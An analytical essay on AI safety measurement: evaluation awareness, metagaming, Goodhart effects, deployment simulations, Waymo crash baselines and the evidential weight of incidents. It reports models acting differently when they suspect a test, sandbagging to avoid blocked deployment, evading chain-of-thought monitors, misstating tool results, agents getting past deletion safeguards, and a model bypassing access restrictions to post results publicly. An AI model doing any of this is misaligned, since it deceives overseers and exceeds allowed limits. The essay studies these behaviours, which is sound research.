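Evaluation awareness can exist inside a model without changing what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the behavioural level, a request that looks like a test gets a different response from one that looks like ordinary use. At the representational level, the model's internal activity differs between the two, whether or not its response does. At the mechanistic level, researchers can identify particular internal features that carry the difference and change the model's behaviour by altering them. The study measures the behavioural effect with a "safety validity gap",

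gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|,

where S is a safety score, such as the refusal rate, and c₁ and c₂ are two versions of the same request, one more test-like than the other. As a control, the researchers also measure the gap on harmless requests, where it should be close to zero.

The formula discards the direction of the gap. A test that makes a model look 20 points safer than it is gets the same result as one that makes it look 20 points more dangerous, although a developer would want to respond to the two very differently. Hsu and Arnesen's work suggests that both errors can happen.

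A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its chain of thought, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate at which models voice this suspicion as a lower bound on how often they have it.

A related habit is metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI, 2026). A model that avoids breaking a rule because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what earns a good grade, as many models were in the test about warnings. In 48% of samples from Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded.

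Metagaming can grow during training without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of o3's training that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model voiced awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of test. In one test, it became steadily more common while the length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

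A likely reason is that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model score well on many tasks, and training rewards high scores. Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the habit. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the OpenAI researchers as saying that they saw more reasoning about reward after giving safety-trained models further capability training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker who worked with OpenAI on the anti-scheming experiment said that some of its alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness.

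More metagaming doesn't always mean better or worse behaviour. Between the end of the capability stage and o3's release, metagaming and misaligned actions both fell on one test and both rose on another. In a test that pressures the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where high scores would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions (deliberately poor answers) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Despite the apparent improvement on the first test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

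thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the earlier model's system card, urges people to say "better on the evals" when they mean that, rather than "better aligned". That is good advice. Evaluation awareness makes a score harder to interpret, because the model may be responding to a purpose that the test's designers never had in mind, but it doesn't always inflate the score.

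### Training towards the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI safety, this might happen when a developer catches a failure, writes a test for it and trains new versions of the model until they pass. If the test is for honesty, training can raise the score by making the model more honest or by teaching it what honesty tests look like, and developers can't tell which from the score alone. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this cycle may favour models that misbehave only when they expect nobody to notice.

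OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) allows a rough check of how far such training carries over to real use. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, such as coding without the necessary access, browsing with broken tools, and answering questions about missing images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. It then compared the model with o3 in similar settings and in conversations representative of real use.

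| Setting | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

Deception fell most in settings that resembled the training tasks and least in realistic conversations. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, though the effect was mild, since deception became less common in all four settings.

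Errors by the monitor may account for some of the difference. The monitor read the models' chain of thought in the realistic conversations. Its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 81%, and its recall (the share of deceptive responses that it flagged) was 84%. If 19% of the flags on o3's responses were wrong, about 0.9% of all its responses were false alarms. If false alarms were equally common for gpt-5-thinking, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking, a more than threefold reduction. The estimate is rough because OpenAI measured precision on an internal dataset, and precision changes with how common deception is. Still, the training may have helped in real use more than the published rates suggest.

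Developers usually guard against Goodhart's law with a held-out test, which they keep out of training. If a model has only learned the answers to particular questions, it will do worse on the held-out ones. But a held-out test loses this advantage if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it, because the test then becomes a target too.

Models can also recognise a test when its questions have been kept secret. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and had it judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, including OpenAI's private tests, compared with 5.38% of the records from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style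 questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it saw such features would pass a held-out test that shared them.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid artificial tasks altogether. As in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, they had a newer model write the next reply in a representative sample of real conversations with an existing model. To forecast how the newer model would behave in use, a language model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in use, the same grader assessed its real replies, so the researchers could check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

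For disallowed content, they also made predictions from a more traditional test, which consists of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. There were 13 cases in which the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), hardly better than a coin toss. For example, GPT-5.2 failed on 3.9% of the difficult prompts about sexual content, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1, but in real use its failures rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. (The simulation got this one wrong too.)

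The 54% slightly understates how well the difficult prompts predicted behaviour. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test made no prediction and Williams and colleagues counted that as an error. Without those three cases, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10. The difficult prompts are also meant to show how a model behaves under pressure.

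For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every failure rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The individual forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented the results of its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. It did much worse on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would fall from 11 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose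 to 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment. In coding work, an exact copy is often impractical because an agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that depend on outside systems, so they had a language model imitate the tools. When this model had no extra information, a second model acting as judge mistook the simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the first model had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

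The models also had much less reason to think about tests in real conversations. GPT-5.2 metagamed in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on all three of the study's measures of awareness. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies.

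GPT-5.2 also rarely voiced awareness of an alignment test in real conversations (0.018%), whereas Hsu and Arnesen found voiced awareness of testing in 4.6–23.5% of their real cases. The two studies used different models and probably different definitions. Hsu and Arnesen also looked at coding sessions in which the model faced something like a warning, which may well be mistaken for a test when it appears in the middle of a task. If so, some behaviour in real use is also a response to an imagined test.

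Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. This would be a useful rough check on a company's claims, at least for chatbots. Neither WildChat nor OpenAI's data helps much with very rare failures.

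### Failure rates measured in real use

Developers have published few failure rates from real use and don't always publish the grader's error rate. The following figures all come from OpenAI. The GPT-5 figures cover deception and factual errors in representative conversations from before the model's release, and the GPT-5.4 figures come from live use in March 2026.

| Failure | Newer model | Baseline | Grader and its known accuracy |
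|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | gpt-5-thinking: 2.1% | o3: 4.8% | Chain-of-thought monitor; precision 81%, recall 84% |
| Factual claims with errors | gpt-5-thinking: 65% fewer | o3 | Language model with web access; agreed with people on 75% of claims |
| Poor responses to people in distress | ChatGPT's default model, 3 October 2025: 65–80% fewer | Version of 15 August 2025 | Not stated |
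| Misstated or invented tool results | GPT-5.4: 0.207% | GPT-5.2: 0.065% | GPT-5 Thinking; no error rate given |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | GPT-5.4: 0.032% | GPT-5.2: 0.013% | GPT-5 Thinking; no error rate given |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | GPT-5.4: 0.005% | GPT-5.2: 0.004% | GPT-5 Thinking; no error rate given |

The 65–80% figure comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes a ChatGPT update that more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI make. The addendum doesn't give the two rates behind the percentage, so readers can't work out how many conversations still went badly.

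OpenAI does report test scores, but it leaves out the error rates of the language models that graded them. The failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on the new mental health test and from 49.3% to 2.4% on the new test of emotional reliance. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. On two self-harm tests that already existed, failures fell by a little under half. OpenAI cautions that these failure rates don't represent average use.

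Williams and colleagues' later figures are less encouraging. Emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall. The October update changed ChatGPT's default model, while Williams and colleagues studied the models that reason before answering, so this rise doesn't contradict the claim about the update. Reinforcement of delusions also rose, from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 replies, but GPT-5.2's rate is based on only about seven flagged replies, so that increase could easily be due to chance.

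When failures are this rare, the grader's accuracy matters a great deal. Wrongly flagging 1 acceptable reply in 50,000 would add 2 flags per 100,000, nearly two-fifths of GPT-5.4's rate for delusions. Grading mistakes can also make safety appear to decline when it hasn't. In a test of hateful content in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the failure rate appeared to rise from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

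Failure rates in real use also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions, other adjustments, and changes in what people asked probably contributed. A company that compared a new model's first two weeks with the old model's last two could mistake such a change for an effect of the new model.

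The same problem affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that before Sol's release, OpenAI ran a simulation on its employees' coding tasks in which Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to at a rate of 0.251%, higher than GPT-5.5's. In the later simulation with Astra, Sol's rate for such actions was 0.135%. The tasks, the simulated tools or the monitor must have differed between the two simulations, unless OpenAI had changed Sol in the meantime. Comparing Astra's 0.063% with Sol's original figure would have given a reduction of three-quarters instead of one-half.

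## What does a baseline from real-world harm look like?

For driverless cars, researchers can count the crashes that injured people and compare that count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Few other AI systems, if any, have a baseline this close to harm. OpenAI's failure rates from real use, for example, are based on replies that a language model judged to be bad, and nobody knows how many of those replies hurt anyone.

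### How far must a car drive without a death?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their benchmark was the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, with miles in place of tasks, gives the distance that cars must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one:

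n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Even then, the tester would only know that the cars are no deadlier than people. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, the tester would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the basic test would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

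The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, accepts that this is normally false, but defends such calculations because they expose claims based on far too little driving. It objects instead that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to those reasons.

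### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's threshold. The company still considers this too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and counts them together with serious-injury crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

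Waymo's newest update shows similar reductions. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for small numbers of events. They don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes up to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
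|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

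Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of these Waymo crashes, somebody else probably drove into the robotaxi, and improving the robotaxi can only partly prevent that.

The update pools data from every software version Waymo has used without a driver. Waymo's reason is that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The result describes the service's whole history, so it could take some time to show that a new version is faulty. The pooled total also includes the miles from the peer-reviewed paper, so the agreement between the update and the paper isn't independent confirmation.

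### Constructing the human driver

No public record shows how often people crash on exactly the streets Waymo uses, so Waymo's researchers built a baseline from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They left out freeways and kept only passenger vehicles.

They then counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. The United States as a whole has 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

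The next adjustment is for place. Dense parts of a city generally have more crashes per mile, and Waymo does a lot of its driving there, so the researchers weighted each area in the human baseline by its share of Waymo's mileage. They could not adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report. Police records miss 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate. Correcting for this means dividing the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. That is outside the interval of 79–85%, so this assumption affects the result more than random variation does. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. However, the reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed, where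 Waymo makes no such correction. This is good evidence that the correction isn't producing the result.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since their crashes involve fewer people who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes of driverless cars from all American operators that were serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. A passenger who wants to know their own risk should ignore the empty trips, but a city that wants fewer injured people can count them as a benefit.

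Some researchers have used a more specific group of human drivers as the baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who do roughly the same job. Over about a million miles, Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers. Cruise, a rival that has since stopped driverless operation, crashed significantly more often than the human drivers, so one company's record can't be generalized to the whole technology. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, a stricter baseline.

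All these baselines include people who drive drunk or look at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo has used a model of such a driver in simulations.

### How independent is the evidence?

Waymo counts the miles, writes the crash reports and publishes the comparison, and its researchers built the human baseline. Outsiders still do not have to take the results on trust, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and the peer-reviewed papers describe the methods.

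The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, built its own baseline. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. This method avoids estimating how many crashes go unreported, but it relies on the researchers' judgement.

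Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes. Its rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower. The three crashes with cyclists were slightly more than the human rate would predict, but three is far too few to support a conclusion.

The San Francisco results depend heavily on the baseline. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 is probably due to location, because Waymo gives extra weight to the areas where it drives most, while IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in the city on Waymo's baseline and 76% fewer on IIHS's. On the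 IIHS baseline, they have only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, with an interval of about 4% to 58% based on 25 crashes.

IIHS's average probably makes human drivers look too safe, since it includes quieter streets that Waymo uses less. It seems well established that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these cities and on these roads. Estimates of the reduction in San Francisco range from about a third to about nine-tenths, depending on which crashes one counts and which human drivers one compares Waymo with.

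Teoh and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how close Waymo is to showing whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were involved in zero or one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but two would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

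The IIHS check isn't fully independent either. It uses Waymo's mileage and relies on crash descriptions written by the operators, which Jang gives reason to treat with care. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that was given only the operators' descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in just 7 of them, even though it was instructed to consider only the contact between the vehicles. Waymo's website also features praise from IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners". That is no reason to dismiss the study, whose results for San Francisco are much less favorable to Waymo than the company's own.

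Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a car "safe", and that robotaxis could undo some of the benefit by adding traffic. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased overall. Waymo misreads its own percentage here. If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaces before total injury crashes rose. But any robotaxi trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds some risk.

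### What general-purpose models lack

Researchers could make these comparisons because driving has a count of exposure, a definition of harm, required reporting and a known rate for human drivers. The two best-known public collections of AI incidents have none of these in a comparable form. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and relies on public submissions that editors review. The OECD's monitor finds cases automatically in news coverage.

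| What a baseline needs | Waymo's cars | AI Incident Database | OECD incident monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted exposure | Miles, published voluntarily | None | None |
| Defined harm | Injury, airbag deployment, death | Broad definition, including near misses and allegations | Broad definition, including hazards that have not yet caused harm |
| Required reporting | Yes, under a federal order | No | No |
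| Human rate | Police records and estimates of miles driven | None | None |

The hardest problem is missing data on exposure, such as miles driven, and it is only partly solved for driving. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Chatbots have a similar problem. OpenAI can express some failures per 100,000 replies because it knows how many replies its models give, but an outsider who reads about a harmful reply doesn't know whether it was one of a million or one of a billion. When people download models and run them on their own computers, even the developer doesn't know how many replies the models give.

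The total number of uses would still be a crude denominator, because uses vary in risk much more than miles driven on the same street. A request for a soup recipe carries very different risks from a day's work with access to a company's servers. A useful rate would need a separate denominator for each kind of task.

The harms are just as varied. Both collections include car crashes, faked videos and false statements by chatbots, so their totals add deaths to embarrassing errors. The OECD's category is so broad that it included the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Researchers could avoid this mixing by counting one well-defined harm, as Waymo does with injuries, but they would then depend on journalists or the people affected to notice and report every case.

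The human error rate is missing too. If a lawyer submits a court filing that cites cases a chatbot invented, a database may well record the incident, but there is no matching record of how often lawyers cite cases wrongly without a chatbot. Comparing the two rates would require samples of filings written with and without chatbots, checked in the same way.

### Why a rising count doesn't show falling safety

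The number of reports in a database depends on at least three things:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

Crash counts can mislead if they aren't adjusted for miles driven. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But their crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, because they drove more than four times as far in 2024.

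For general-purpose models, the share of failures that someone reports is also unknown, and it probably changes as the press takes more interest in AI. In the earlier example of a system whose use triples while its failure rate halves, total failures rise by half. If the share of failures that reach a database also doubled, the database would show three times as many incidents, even though each use was half as risky. A threefold rise in the failure rate, with everything else unchanged, would produce the same count. A falling count is just as hard to interpret, because reporters may have lost interest.

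Compulsory reporting helps, but it doesn't make a raw count meaningful. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records. After they removed duplicates, 977 incidents remained, of which 736 were usable crashes on public roads with the automation in control. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of these to the police. There were more than ten times as many records as crashes comparable with human ones. In June 2025, the regulator also raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so the count could fall even if the cars' driving didn't change.

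Without a denominator, researchers can still compare the mix of incidents. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But that share could be smaller because driverless cars have more crashes of other kinds, so it doesn't show that they have fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. Waymo's mileage does show this for its own cars. An AI developer could provide the same kind of evidence by publishing how often people use its models for a given task alongside the number of confirmed harms, as long as it looked equally hard for those harms each year.

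## What can be concluded from anecdotes and single incidents?

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a system can behave in a certain way. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system does so, or why.

In July 2026, OpenAI described an incident involving a long-running model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour getting around restrictions on outside access and then submitted its results to GitHub.

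The submission proves that this can happen, but it doesn't show whether it would happen in one such task in ten or one in ten thousand. The case also fits several explanations, each of which would require a different fix. The model may have prioritized the contest's rules, it may have lost track of its original instruction during a long run, or it may have treated the restrictions as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

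### How much one incident reveals about frequency

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in either 1 in 1,000 sessions or 1 in 100,000, and a user reports that it has happened. If sessions are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 10,000 sessions, that chance is more than 99.99% at the higher rate and about 9.5% at the lower one, so such a report is about ten times as likely at the higher rate. A manager who had given the higher rate a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now put the odds at about 10 to 4, or a little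 over 70%.

Over 10 million sessions, the higher rate would produce about 10,000 failures and the lower one about 100. At least one failure is practically certain at either rate, so the manager should stay at 20%.

| Sessions | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
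| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

These ratios assume that the manager knows only that at least one failure happened, which is all an anecdote usually establishes. If someone had checked all 10,000 sessions and found exactly one failure, the evidence would instead favour the lower rate by about 200 to one. At the higher rate, 10,000 sessions would produce about ten failures on average, and only about one such sample in 2,200 would contain exactly one. At the lower rate, 9% of samples would.

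The share of failures that people report also matters. If only one failure in 1,000 becomes public, 10 million sessions would produce about ten public reports at the higher rate and 0.1 at the lower one. Seeing at least one public report would then favour the higher rate by ten to one again.

### The ape-language comparison

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers collected many impressive anecdotes about apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language, and Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace shared the excitement until he documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it was only a repetitive request for an orange. Funding for the field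 collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all from AISI, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming was repeating the mistakes of the ape-language studies. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss a well-known anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript weren't public when they wrote, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the researcher had also hinted at the lie. The case shows that GPT-4 could write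 a deceptive message, but not that it could devise and carry out the plan by itself.

A study that reports percentages can be as hard to interpret as an anecdote if it lacks a suitable control. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it gave more of them than when it was told to answer correctly. They took this as a warning about "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, but obedience explains the result equally well. In a study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, when the model may just have been playing badly.

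Many experiments on scheming give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of maths problems and to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating these experiments with a harmless story. For example, a model could be told to recommend one of two desserts and then informed that the other is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers about shutdown, the wavering about shutdown is poor evidence of a drive to survive. They also complain that researchers have no agreed theory of what counts as scheming, so almost any alarming behaviour can qualify.

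Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "understand", "willing" and "pretending", which imply that models have beliefs and intentions. For example, researchers found that models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. But a model that can recognise a test in a transcript may not recognise when it is being tested itself. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's wishes.

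A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of this. A prompt can make a model show almost any tendency, so a failure rate without a good control is nearly worthless as evidence of the model's own tendencies. Controls matter less for other claims. One demonstration can show that a model is capable of a behaviour too sophisticated to come about by accident. Red teams, who deliberately try to make a model fail, can disprove a claim such as "this model always follows its rules" with one counterexample.

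This defence seems right, as long as nobody later cites the counterexample as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they also want to know whether the behaviour is repeatable. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and one call isn't enough to tell which.

The same researcher rejected the charge about language, arguing that if models play characters, the one users normally meet is the helpful assistant, and what that character seems to want matters for safety. Another reply was that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, since it means trying to convince someone of something one believes to be false.

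Summerfield and colleagues use nearly the same definition of deception, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They ask researchers to show experimentally that the model had accurate information when it gave a false answer. If a model answers correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure, "the model deceived the user" is a reasonable summary. Without such a check, "the model gave the user false information" is safer.

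### Have later studies done better?

OpenAI's 2025 experiment with anti-scheming training counted a defined behaviour, covert action, and compared treated with untreated copies of the same models. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates propensity, an agent's tendency to attempt something, from capability, its ability to carry it out. It varies the conditions to see when agents scheme on their own, and separately gives them guidance to see how well they can scheme. It also checks whether scheming in an agent's written reasoning leads to action, and whether agents take such actions without that reasoning.

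The same language model simulates the tools' responses for every agent and condition, so a change of simulator can't explain differences in the results. This largely answers the criticism about controls, but the situations are still artificial. The agents tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the design will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

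In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming in real use. They collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X as screenshots or chat links, and scored them on a nine-point scale. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important ones.

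The collection is good evidence that behaviours known from experiments also occur outside them, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. Dividing the 698 cases by the 183,420 transcripts gives 0.4%, but the transcripts came from a search for words related to AI and scheming, and nobody knows how many other sessions had no incident to post about. The total also includes "scheming-related" cases, such as open disobedience, which aren't scheming because they aren't secret. Screenshots, unlike links to chats, can also be faked.

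Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But if the number of agent sessions also rose 2.9-fold, the two increases together would account for all of it.

### Turning a case into a measurement

An incident becomes much more useful once investigators can reproduce it. For the GitHub case, they would save everything that might have affected the outcome, including the model version, both sets of instructions, the tools, the restrictions and the full log. They would then rerun the same task, say 50 times. If the model published its results in 12 of those runs (an invented number), the behaviour would be repeatable, with a rate of 24% on this task.

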